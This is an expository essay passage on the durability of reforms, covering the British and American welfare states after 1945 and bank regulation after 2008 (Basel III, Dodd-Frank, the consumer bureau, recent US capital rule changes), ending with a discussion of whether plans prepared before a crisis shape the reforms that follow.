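Republicans won control of Congress in 1946. Truman campaigned on national health insurance in 1948 and won, and Democrats regained Congress, but many southern Democrats opposed the plan. The American Medical Association spent about $1.5 million, a very large sum for lobbying at the time, on a 1949 campaign against "socialized medicine".

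British doctors were just as hostile. In early 1948 they voted by nearly nine to one against the terms of the new health service. Bevan let hospital consultants keep their private patients and promised family doctors that they would not become salaried employees, and most joined by July. He had to bargain only over details because his party had already used its majority to pass the law. Truman needed the support of committee chairmen who could block a bill by not acting on it. This fits one of Obinger and Schmitt's weaker results, that countries with more institutions able to block a law were slower to adopt family allowances.

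The war had also produced an alternative to Truman's plan, because wage controls let American employers offer health insurance when they could not offer higher pay. Fewer than one American in ten had private hospital insurance in 1940, but about half did by 1950. Unions that had supported the plan could now bargain for coverage for their own members, and insurers and employers had reason to defend the private system.

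Much of America's postwar welfare spending went to veterans. The GI Bill of 1944 paid for the education and training of 7.8 million of them. In 1950 war-related benefits made up a larger share of social spending in the United States, Canada and Japan than in Germany or Austria, which had built larger welfare states before the war. Elderly and poor Americans did not get public health insurance until 1965, during an economic boom.

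### The Conservatives after 1951

Opponents of the British reforms soon came to power. The Conservatives, who had voted against the health service bill, won a small majority in October 1951 and governed until 1964. In 1952 two of their rising MPs, Iain Macleod and Enoch Powell, asked in a pamphlet why any social service should be free of a means test.

Labour began charging for dentures and spectacles in 1951, which led Bevan to resign from the cabinet. The Conservatives added a charge for prescriptions the next year, and in 1953 they asked the economist Claude Guillebaud to lead an inquiry into how to avoid "a rising charge" on the Treasury.

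The inquiry found that the cost was hardly rising in real terms. Net spending in England and Wales rose from £371.5 million in 1949–50 to £430.5 million in 1953–54, but at constant prices the rise was only £11 million, and the cost per head was almost unchanged after allowing for an ageing population. The cost fell from 3.75 to 3.25 per cent of national output. Even dental spending fell more because of lower fees and a shrinking backlog of patients than because of the new charges.

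The Guillebaud committee also considered proposals to reorganise the service, including handing the hospitals to local councils. It rejected them all, mainly because the service was only seven years old and its staff needed time to learn to work together. Most of the organisations that gave evidence agreed. The government had commissioned the inquiry to look for savings, but the resulting report was a strong argument for leaving the service alone.

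The National Health Service survived when the Conservatives, who had voted against the bill creating it, returned to power in 1951. This was a weaker test of its durability than their vote suggests, because they had promised free health care themselves in 1944 and had mainly opposed Bevan's way of running hospitals. By 1951 most of the population had used the service. Labour had also paid full pensions from 1946, although Beveridge had wanted to phase them in over 20 years, so millions of people already stood to lose benefits if the reforms were reversed.

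It is less clear whether the reforms still did their job. In Hansard (1956), the record of debates in Parliament, the health minister presented the health service's falling share of national output as proof of efficiency, arguing that the service was treating more people for less. The MP who had questioned him called it a false economy. According to figures in Hansard (1960), the service's gross cost for Great Britain fell from 3.7 per cent of national output in 1949 to 3.5 per cent in 1951, under Labour, and was 3.3 or 3.4 per cent for most of the 1950s.

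The saving came partly from low investment in hospital buildings. Guillebaud and colleagues found that hospital investment was running at about a third of its prewar rate in real terms, and that about 45 per cent of hospitals dated from before 1891. The Conservatives began a large building programme only in 1962, launched by Powell, the minister who had co-written the pamphlet.

Beveridge's promise of a benefit that people could live on did worse. Both parties kept the insurance benefits too low for many people without other income. Beveridge had expected means-tested assistance to become a minor scheme, but the number of allowances it paid rose from under a million in 1948 to nearly two million by 1960.

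### Thatcher, Reagan and quieter cuts

Margaret Thatcher, who led Britain from 1979 to 1990, was a harder test for the welfare state because she wanted a smaller state and had a large majority for most of that time. In 1982 a government think tank suggested replacing the health service with private insurance. The paper leaked, and within weeks she promised the Conservative conference that the service was safe.

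Pierson, in *Dismantling the Welfare State?*, compared what Thatcher and Ronald Reagan did to pensions, housing and income support. He found that both usually fell well short of their aims, and that social programmes survived better than most other parts of the postwar settlement. Housing was the main exception. Thatcher's government sold more than a million council homes to their tenants, many at a large discount, and Reagan sharply cut new spending on subsidised housing. The sales worked politically because, unlike most cuts, they left some people better off.

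Neither Reagan nor Thatcher openly attacked the whole welfare state, so its survival may show only that they did not try very hard. But Reagan dropped his 1981 proposal on early retirement after an outcry, and Thatcher abandoned the private insurance idea within weeks. Both seem to have stopped trying because of how voters reacted, as Pierson's theory predicts.

Later critics think he missed important cuts in benefits. From 1980 Thatcher's government raised the basic state pension only in line with prices, whereas it had previously risen with earnings when those grew faster. Few pensioners noticed a loss in any one year, but the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings in 1979 to about a sixth by the late 2000s. In 1982 the government also abolished the earnings-related supplement to unemployment benefit. The Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme measured the share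 of a worker's wage that sickness, accident and unemployment insurance replaced in 18 rich countries. They found substantial cuts after the 1970s, with some of the largest in Britain.

Jacob Hacker makes a related argument about the United States. The main programmes survived, but jobs became less secure and employers withdrew pensions and health cover, while Congress did little to fill the gaps. The welfare state therefore covered a smaller share of the risks people faced, although its budget had not fallen.

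Pierson's account and his critics' are compatible, because some groups can resist cuts better than others. Since 2011 British governments have raised the basic pension at least as fast as earnings in almost every year. Unemployment benefit has had no such protection and is now worth about an eighth of average earnings, although Beveridge wanted the two benefits to be equal. Family allowances, which became child benefit in the late 1970s, still reach most families, though since 2013 the government has taken the money back from high earners.

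Total spending figures don't show these differences. Public social spending in 17 rich countries rose from 7.9 per cent of GDP in 1960 to 17.9 per cent in 2000, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. Much of this growth came after the effect of the war had faded. Spending was just over 30 per cent of GDP in Austria, Finland and France in 2024. The average across all OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, rose from 20 per cent in 2019 to 23 per cent in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and fell back to about 20.5 per cent by 2022.

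The 2008 crash eventually had the opposite effect in Britain, where governments cut social programmes to repair the public finances. According to the OECD's *Attitudes Towards Social Risks and Social Protection in the United Kingdom*, real social spending per person in 2019 was nearly $1,000 below its 2012 peak.

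## Financial reform after 2008

The crash that eventually led British governments to cut social programmes also led governments across the rich world to tighten the rules for banks. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008, and over the following months governments in the United States and Europe used public money to keep other banks open. Regulators concluded that banks had borrowed too much and had too little money of their own to absorb losses.

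### Capital and liquidity

A bank's capital, or equity, is the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more of it can lose more before it fails to repay its depositors and lenders. Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in March 2008, had about $395 billion of assets and $12 billion of equity, according to Davis-Diver's *The Best Protection Against Financial Crises Is Being Destroyed* (2026). A fall of about 3 per cent in the value of its assets would have wiped out its shareholders.

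The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the main financial centres, agreed new standards in 2010, known as Basel III. The committee has no legal power, so each member country must write the standards into its own rules. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the safest kind of capital, from 2 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 4.5 per cent. It added a buffer of 2.5 per cent, and a bank that dips into the buffer must limit its dividends and bonuses. The largest banks must hold still more capital because their failure would do the most damage.

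Suppose a bank owns government bonds worth 500, mortgages worth 300 and business loans worth 200. If the rules weight the bonds at zero, the mortgages at 50 per cent and the business loans at 100 per cent, the bank's risk-weighted assets are 350. At 7 per cent it needs 24.5 of common equity, which is less than 2.5 per cent of its total assets. Risk weights can be badly wrong, as they were for many mortgage securities before 2008. Basel III therefore also includes a leverage ratio, which ignores the weights and requires capital of at least 3 per cent of total assets, or 30 for this bank.

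A bank can have enough capital and still run out of cash. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold bonds to cover the withdrawals it could expect in a bad month. A companion rule limits how far banks can fund long-term loans with short-term borrowing.

Banks now have much more capital than they did during the crisis. At about 30 of the largest American banks, common equity rose from 5.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 11.6 per cent at the end of 2013. By the end of 2025 it was about 13 per cent at large and small banks alike, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fed reports strong banking conditions while highlighting recent supervision changes* (2026). Starting from the depths of the crisis exaggerates the rise, but the stricter definition of capital in the recent figures understates it. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig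 think the increase is far too small and want banks to have equity of 20 to 30 per cent of total assets, without risk weights.

### Other new rules

In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate national regulators. Each year it lists about 30 banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and these banks must meet the capital surcharge. The board was not created by treaty and cannot order governments to do anything.

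The main American law was the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Only three Republicans in each house of Congress voted for it. Five of its parts matter most here.

- **Stress tests.** Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much the largest banks would lose in an imaginary severe recession. Since 2020 the result has helped to set each bank's capital requirement. As Particle News' *Fed sets final bank by bank capital requirements effective Oct 1* explains, a large bank must have the 4.5 per cent minimum, a stress buffer of at least 2.5 per cent and any surcharge for its size.
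- **Living wills.** Large banks must write plans for their own orderly failure, so that governments need not rescue them.
- **The Volcker rule.** Banks may not trade for their own profit with money that deposit insurance makes cheap to borrow, and may put only small amounts into hedge funds.
- **Central clearing.** A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of most standard derivatives and collects collateral from both. In 2008 the insurer AIG had sold protection on mortgage securities without setting aside enough to pay, and the government rescued it partly to protect the banks on the other side of those deals.
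- **The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.** Seven agencies had shared the job of protecting borrowers, and for most of them it was a sideline. The new bureau took over most of that work.

Britain went further than the United States in separating banks' activities. A 2013 law, in force since 2019, requires large banking groups to put ordinary deposits and loans into a separate, "ring-fenced" company with its own capital. The group may still own an investment bank, but the ring-fenced company may not do most kinds of trading.

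The European Union's reform mainly transferred power over banks from national to European authorities. When a euro-area government ran short of money, banks that held its bonds weakened, and when the banks needed rescuing, the government's debts grew. To break this link, the European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest banks in 2014, and a new European body took charge of closing failed ones. The European Commission proposed common deposit insurance in 2015, but governments have never agreed to it, so depositors still depend on national schemes that cover up to €100,000 per depositor at each bank. Germany has long argued that other countries' banks must first reduce their risks, because otherwise German banks would help to pay for failures elsewhere. The dispute resembles a war of attrition over who would bear the cost.

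### Did anything fundamental change?

Eric Helleiner argued in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014) that the crash had changed international finance surprisingly little. The G20 took much of the credit for managing the emergency, but he thinks the US Federal Reserve did more by lending dollars to other central banks, which had borrowed more than $500 billion by the end of 2008. The dollar remained the world's main currency. The new international standards mostly adjusted a market-friendly system, and the Financial Stability Board had little more power than the forum it replaced.

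Colin Crouch argued in *The Strange Non-Death of Neoliberalism* (2011) that the crisis had strengthened the political power of giant companies. Governments had rescued banks because they were too important to fail, and then cut public services to repair their own finances.

In *The System Worked* (2014), Daniel Drezner defended the G20, the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the main central banks, judging them by whether they had prevented a second Great Depression. World trade fell by about 12 per cent in 2009 but had recovered by the end of 2010; after 1929 it had kept falling for years. Few governments imposed large new tariffs. The Basel Committee agreed its new standards within about two years of Lehman's failure, whereas the previous version had taken five.

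| | Institutions judged | Standard applied |
|---|---|---|
| Helleiner | The dollar, the G20 and the international bodies that set financial rules | Did their structure and power change? |
| Crouch | Relations between states, markets and large companies | Did companies lose political power? |
| Drezner | The G20, the IMF, the WTO and central banks | Did they keep the world economy open and growing? |

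Helleiner and Drezner can both be right, because a system can cope well with an emergency without changing. Success may explain the lack of change, as Roubini and Mihm argued about the rescues in general. The evidence on how the IMF is governed favours Helleiner. Its members agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies more votes, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015.

None of the three books is mainly about national banking law, where the changes were largest. All three also came out before the Volcker rule took full effect in 2015 and British ring-fencing in 2019. Crouch's claim has held up best, because banks have since regained enough influence to win back part of what they had lost.

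### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2016, and in June 2017 the House voted to repeal much of Dodd-Frank. The Senate never took up that bill, and in May 2018 Congress passed a narrower law with the votes of 17 members of the Senate Democratic caucus. It raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, the law left the choice of which rules to keep to the Federal Reserve, which relaxed many of them in 2019.

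Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, whose value fell as interest rates rose. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March and soon guaranteed all its deposits.

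The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by vice chair for supervision Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first but also found that the 2019 rule changes had weakened supervision. Under the old rules, the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio and would have been about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. That shortfall might have forced the managers to act sooner.

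Defenders of the 2018 law say that supervisors already knew about many of the bank's problems and did not make it fix them. The stress test for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, so it would not have tested for the danger that sank the bank. The liquidity rule would not have covered a run in which customers tried to withdraw more than four-fifths of all deposits in two days. A later outside review gives this side some support. The Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (*Securities Times*) reports in *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026) that the consultancy Starling blamed the division of authority between the Federal Reserve's board in Washington and its regional banks.

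The law probably made the failure somewhat more likely without being its main cause. Congress did not require the 2019 changes, so the Federal Reserve is as responsible for them as Congress is.

### Bank capital since 2023

In July 2023 the three federal bank regulators proposed to adopt the last parts of Basel III. The plan would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19 per cent, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that approves of the later reversal. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives an average of 16 per cent for all affected banking groups. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, saying it would reduce lending. In September 2024 Barr outlined a version with an increase of about 9 per cent, but the regulators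 never adopted it. He gave up the vice chair's post in early 2025, and President Trump's choice, Michelle Bowman, replaced him.

The regulators then reversed direction and, in November 2025, loosened the extra leverage ratio for the eight largest American banking groups. The change lowered the requirement by less than 2 per cent for the groups as a whole but by more than a quarter for their main banking subsidiaries. The regulators said that the old ratio had discouraged banks from dealing in safe government bonds. Barr, still a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the change.

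On 19 March 2026 the regulators replaced the 2023 plan with three proposals. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes them as new risk-based rules for the largest banks, new risk weights for other banks and a new way to calculate the surcharge. The regulators' announcement, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (Federal Reserve, 2026), credits the post-crisis rules with making banks much more resilient and presents the proposals as a way to match capital more closely to risk.

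Capital requirements would fall by about 4.8 per cent for the largest banks and by nearly 8 per cent for banks with less than $100 billion of assets, R Street Institute reports. A 4.8 per cent cut would lower a requirement of 11.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets to about 10.9 per cent. The Federal Reserve's board approved the package by six votes to one. Barr dissented, warning that it could "harm the resilience of banks and the U.S. financial system" and lead other countries to lower their own standards. The largest banks were still lobbying for further reductions when the comment period closed in June, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026).

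One change in the package would make the rules stricter. Banks with more than $100 billion of assets would have to subtract some unrealised losses on bonds from their capital, over five years from 2027, according to the software company Regnology's *A decisive moment for U.S. capital framework* (2026). Most mid-sized banks can currently ignore those losses. The change only partly responds to Silicon Valley Bank's failure, because most of that bank's losses were on bonds it had promised to hold to maturity, which the new rule would still exclude.

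On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The board scheduled the vote for 10 December, according to an investor newsletter (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

Congress has moved more slowly. In July 2026 the House passed a bank deregulation package with votes from both parties, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate (Williams, 2026, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*).

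### Easier tests and fewer inspectors

The stress tests have changed too. In October 2025, after banks had sued over the secrecy of the process, the Federal Reserve proposed letting the public comment on the models and scenarios it uses (Federal Reserve, 2025). The board adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. It will ask for comments every year and average each bank's capital losses in the tests over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

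Banks argue that large swings from year to year make planning difficult and that a regulator should explain a calculation that can cost them billions. The argument is reasonable, but a bank that knows the model in detail can move into assets whose risk the model understates. It would then pass the test more easily without being any safer.

In the 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the banks would lose $708 billion and that their capital would fall by 1.6 percentage points. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since 2020. The result did not change any bank's capital requirement because the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to freeze the stress buffers until 2027.

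Supervision is also becoming lighter. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board said it would cut its supervision staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and is funded by their fees, has cut those fees by 25 per cent for 2027, Gayed reports. A revised rating system classes more large banks as well managed, which lets them expand more freely, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has proposed raising the asset threshold at which banks must file its version of living wills from $50 billion to $100 billion, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (June 2026)*.

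### The consumer bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau grew out of a 2007 proposal, and Congress designed it to be hard to weaken. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so opponents cannot cut its funding in the annual budget. The president could dismiss its single director only for serious misconduct. By its own count, the bureau has won about $21 billion for consumers in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief since it opened in 2011.

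The design protected the bureau from Congress better than from the president. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. The director must also request the bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve, and Mick Mulvaney, Trump's first acting director, requested nothing in one quarter of 2018. Russell Vought did the same in February 2025, soon after becoming acting director. His staff dropped many of the bureau's lawsuits, including one accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of interest.

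The bureau had about 1,700 employees at the start of 2025, and the administration tried to dismiss up to 90 per cent of them. A federal judge stopped the dismissals in March 2025. After more than a year of appeals, the administration asked to carry out a smaller plan immediately. On 19 June 2026 the appeals court refused and sent the case back to the judge, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

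Reuters puts the new cuts at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes them as about half of the remaining staff. Both figures can be right if Reuters is counting from the original staff of 1,700, which would mean about 1,100 remained before these cuts. In May the CFPB ordered all its staff to move to Washington, which will probably lead many to resign, and in June Trump nominated a vocal critic to run it.

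In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding arrangement by seven votes to two. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by nearly half. The Justice Department then argued that the Federal Reserve, which was losing money, had no earnings with which to fund the bureau. A judge rejected this argument in December 2025, and in January 2026 Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, requested $145 million. The bureau remains lawful and funded, but the people who run it want it to do very little.

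### Iceland's constitution

Iceland's crisis was much larger relative to its economy. The country's three main banks, whose assets were about ten times its annual output, collapsed within a week in October 2008. Protests brought down the government in January 2009, and many Icelanders blamed the political system as well as the bankers. The constitution dated from independence in 1944, and politicians had been promising to replace it ever since.

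In 2010 a forum of about 950 people in Iceland, most of them chosen at random, discussed what a new constitution should contain. Voters then elected 25 citizens to write it. The Supreme Court annulled the election over faults in the voting procedure, so parliament appointed nearly all the same people to a council. The council published its drafts online, took public comments and agreed on a text unanimously in July 2011. In a referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of voters wanted the text to be the basis of a new constitution. More than 80 per cent wanted natural resources that were not privately owned to belong to the nation, which threatened the owners of fishing rights.

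The referendum was only advisory. Parliament had to approve the text, hold an election and then approve it again. It ran out of time before the election of April 2013, which the governing parties lost to parties that had little enthusiasm for the draft. Later parliaments have not adopted it.

Iceland had both public anger and a finished draft of a new constitution, a combination that is often missing after a crisis. But under the old constitution, two successive parliaments had to approve the change. The anger lasted about four years, and by 2013 the economy was growing again. By contrast, the emergency limits on taking money out of the country, which parliament passed in November 2008, needed no second vote and lasted until 2017.

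### The three tests

Nearly all the main banking reforms have been law for more than ten years, but none for 25. Republicans, who opposed the American measures, have twice held the presidency and both houses of Congress since those measures passed, in 2017 and 2018 and again from 2025.

| Measure | Still law after 10 years? | Survived its opponents? | Doing its job in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
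| Basel III capital and liquidity rules (US) | Yes | Yes, with reductions | Largely; capital is about 13% of risk-weighted assets |
| Financial Stability Board | Still exists | Unknown; no government has tried to close it | Yes, but its job is only to coordinate |
| Stress tests | Yes | Yes, for fewer banks | In part; banks can now study the models |
| Living wills | Yes | Yes, for fewer banks | Doubtful |
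| Volcker rule | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | Largely, at big banks |
| Central clearing | Yes | Yes | Yes; clearing houses handle about three-quarters of interest rate derivatives |
| Consumer bureau | Yes | In law only | Barely |
| UK ring-fencing | Yes | Unknown; all main parties backed it | Yes, for fewer banks since 2025 |
| EU banking union | Yes | Unknown | In part; no common deposit insurance |
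| Iceland's constitution | Never enacted | – | – |

Doubts about living wills come mostly from events in 2023. When Credit Suisse was failing that March, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it down, but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees. In the same month, American regulators protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, which had filed its first living will only three months earlier.

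The post-crisis increase in capital requirements appears hard to reverse. The common equity requirement for a large American bank rose from 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets before the crisis to about 11.5 per cent. The March 2026 proposals would lower it to about 10.9 per cent, reversing only about 6 per cent of the increase. Banks have also built their business around the new rules. Clearing houses now lobby for central clearing because they earn fees from every trade they handle.

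Supervision fits the regulatory cycle better. The relaxations of 2018 and 2019 came during a long expansion, and since 2025 regulators have cut staff and eased stress tests while banks have been profitable. But the bank failures of 2023, which included three of the four largest in American history, led only to a proposal that regulators later dropped, rather than the tightening expected under the cycle. Either the rescues worked so well that voters did not become angry, or the failures were too small to count as a crisis.

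Neither theory accounts for lending that moves outside the rules. Investment funds, insurers and other nonbank firms now hold about half of the world's financial assets. According to American Banker, the Federal Reserve's supervisors have named the rapid growth of bank lending to these firms as an emerging risk. The reforms caused some of this growth, because when a bank must hold more capital against a loan, a fund can make that loan more cheaply. Regulators could keep every capital rule of 2010, and those rules could still protect a smaller part of the financial system each year.

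## Whether plans made before a crisis shape what follows

Two of the best-known financial reforms were proposed before the crashes that led to them. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, suggested a consumer finance agency in 2007, and members of Congress had been introducing deposit insurance bills since 1886. Such cases seem to support Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas lying around. Reformers often conclude that they should write their plan early and wait. This makes sense if the chance to act is short, officials take whatever plan already exists, and plans written in calm times work better or last longer than plans written in a hurry.

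### Policy windows and focusing events

The standard account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. Problems reach officials through disasters or bad statistics. Proposals circulate among specialists, who revise and combine them for years, often before anyone in power is interested. Politics shifts with elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives a proposal's supporters a chance to push it. Major change is likely only if somebody, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, connects all three processes.

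Windows close when the public loses interest, when officials think they have dealt with the problem, or when nobody has a workable proposal.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon and harmful, and which officials and the public learn of at about the same time. A bank run qualifies, but a slow rise in household debt does not. Birkland found that similar disasters had different effects on policy. Earthquake scientists and engineers formed an organised group that used each large earthquake to press for research and safer building. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and congressional attention after them went mostly to relief. In the earthquake case, it helped to have a group of people with a shared programme, not just a written plan.

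### How long windows stay open

Legislators have more time to act after a financial crash than is assumed in the advice to prepare plans beforehand. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, which left time to devise new rules. For example, the Volcker rule was not in the administration's reform plan of June 2009, but President Obama endorsed it in January 2010 and it was law by July.

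Emergency measures allow much less time. In April 2008 two Treasury officials wrote a memo called "Break the Glass", which set out how the government could buy mortgage assets from banks if the crisis worsened. In September the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to do roughly that. Eleven days after the law passed, the Treasury announced that it would instead put $250 billion directly into banks, which the memo had listed as an alternative. The preparation helped officials ask for the money quickly, but they changed the main design once they had to use it.

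### Fifty years of deposit insurance bills

Members of Congress introduced 150 bills for federal deposit insurance between 1886 and 1933, according to *The Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance* (Calomiris and White, 1994). Six states had adopted their own insurance schemes before the Civil War, and three worked well. Those three, in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa, each covered only about thirty banks, which had strong reasons to police one another because they shared the losses. The schemes in New York, Vermont and Michigan limited what each bank owed toward losses and supervised banks poorly, and all three were insolvent by the 1840s.

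Eight more states set up bank insurance schemes between 1907 and 1917, copying the design that had failed. The schemes covered hundreds of small banks, too many for any one bank to gain much by watching the rest. Insured banks took large risks during the wartime farm boom, and all eight schemes collapsed in the 1920s.

By 1933 opponents were using this record to argue against federal deposit insurance. The American Bankers Association published a detailed study of the failures. Roosevelt, his Treasury secretary and Senator Carter Glass, the Democrats' main authority on banking, all opposed federal insurance. According to the FDIC's history of the scheme, they believed it would cost too much and subsidise badly run banks.

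Henry Steagall, who chaired the House banking committee, would not accept a banking bill without deposit insurance. Glass wanted to separate commercial from investment banking and would not accept a bill that included insurance. Glass's view had prevailed in the Democrats' 1932 platform. The deadlock ended because bank failures had now cost people money in every part of the country. Voters pressed Congress for insurance, Glass concluded that Congress would add it whatever he did, and he and Steagall each accepted the other's reform.

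Chance also played a part. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wanted a temporary fund to start months before the permanent scheme, and Vice President Garner interrupted an impeachment trial to let the Senate vote on it. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* argues that financial laws often depend on fragile coalitions and accidents like these.

Like the earlier bills, the law charged every bank the same rate however risky it was, but its fund was national and could spread losses beyond the farm states. It also capped cover at a temporary limit of $2,500, which protected 97 per cent of depositors but only 24 per cent of the money on deposit. The uniform rate lasted until 1993, after the savings and loan crisis had shown how much it could cost to insure reckless lenders at low rates.

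Deposit insurance therefore gives the claim about prepared plans only partial support. Calomiris and White think the United States would probably not have adopted it without the Depression, and the long debate gave Steagall a worked-out design. But the officials in charge opposed deposit insurance, and it had a well-prepared rival in branch banking. Both sides agreed that banks would be safer if they could open branches over a wide area, because a bank with loans in many places can survive a bad harvest in one of them. Canada had a few large banks of this kind, and none failed in the Depression. Branch banking had been gaining ground in the United States in the 1920s, but it lost in 1933, when the public was blaming big banks for the slump. Both plans had been prepared before the crisis, so preparation cannot explain why deposit insurance won.

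### From toasters to the consumer bureau

Warren's *Unsafe at Any Rate* proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modelled on the agency that sets safety standards for household goods. She wrote that families could buy a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of costing them their home, though nobody could buy a toaster with the same chance of burning down the house. The commission would collect data on loans and credit cards, write disclosure rules and make lenders change dangerous products before selling them. In 2005, companies with no federal supervision made 52 per cent of subprime mortgages, the high-cost loans to borrowers with weak credit, and banks that disliked their regulator could switch to another. Warren therefore wanted one agency to regulate the product, whoever sold it.

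A bill based closely on the proposal reached Congress in September 2008 but did not pass. The Obama administration then wrote its own version. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (Levitin 2013) attributes that version mainly to two Treasury officials, Michael Barr and Eric Stein. Barr added ideas from his own academic work.

| | Warren, 2007 | Treasury, 2009 | The law, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
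| Who runs it | A commission | A board | One director |
| Where it sits | On its own or in an existing agency | On its own | Inside the Federal Reserve, but independent of its board |
| Main power over products | Changes before sale | Lenders must also offer a simple standard product | A ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |

Banks fought hardest against the standard product, or "plain vanilla," rule, and Congress dropped it. Congress also left out car dealers and most insurance, although Warren had wanted to cover life insurance. But it kept the central idea of a single agency whose main job was to protect borrowers. In March 2008 the Bush administration's Treasury had also suggested one regulator for how all financial firms treat their customers, so something similar might have emerged without Warren.

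Some specialists doubted the model itself. In the Tobin Project's *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (2009), the law professor Katherine Porter objected that a loan is more like a drug than a toaster, because it can help some people and harm others. She wanted lenders to run trials of new products, as drug companies do, and give the results to the regulator. Congress did not adopt this proposal either.

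The switch from Warren's proposed commission to a single director had its greatest effect in court. In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court called this the critical difference from her plan when it ended the director's protection from dismissal. A commission would have avoided that ruling, though its members would probably have lost the same protection after *Trump v. Slaughter* in 2026.

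### Plans that nobody used

In March 1933, as the banks were reopening, economists at the University of Chicago circulated a confidential plan for a much deeper reform. Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, soon passed it to Roosevelt. An ordinary bank that takes deposits of 100 might keep 10 in cash and lend 90, so it fails if too many customers want their money at once. Under the Chicago Plan, banks that took deposits would have to hold the full 100 in cash or at the Federal Reserve, so a run could not break them. Separate companies would make loans with money from investors who had agreed to bear the risk.

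Roosevelt did not adopt the Chicago Plan, and a Senate bill based on it failed in 1934. Banks would have lost the income they earned by lending deposits, and Congress had just calmed depositors with federal deposit insurance, which left small banks much as they were. The plan had an elegant design, but no committee chairman would block other legislation until it passed, as Steagall had done for deposit insurance.

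No major country adopted full reserves after the 2008 crash, although the plan had been available for 75 years and Friedman had endorsed the idea. Late preparation could explain why the plan failed at first, since it was only days old when it reached the president, but it doesn't explain the lack of adoption after 2008. In 2012 two economists at the International Monetary Fund published a study finding large benefits from full reserves, but in 2018 Swiss voters rejected a version of the idea by about three to one.

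Historians usually start from a law and trace it back, so they find an older proposal behind almost every reform and overlook the proposals that were never adopted. Many proposals failed after the crash of 2008. For example, the Senate rejected a plan to let bankruptcy judges reduce mortgage debts, by 51 votes to 45, and a cap on the size of the largest banks, by 61 to 33.

Most reforms passed after a crisis can come from plans made beforehand, even if most such plans are never adopted. For example, a country might pass ten reforms after a crash, nine of them copied from older plans. If 300 plans were in circulation, each had on average only a 3 per cent chance of being adopted. A government therefore has good reason to keep a stock of plans, though the author of any one of them should expect it to fail.

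### Romano's case against legislating in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, agrees that politicians in a crisis turn to ideas that already exist, and thinks this is much of the problem. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed almost unanimously in July 2002, weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. In a 2005 article she argued that advocates had been promoting its rules on company boards and auditors for years. One of them barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audited. Most of the studies she reviewed had found no sign that such sales made audits worse.

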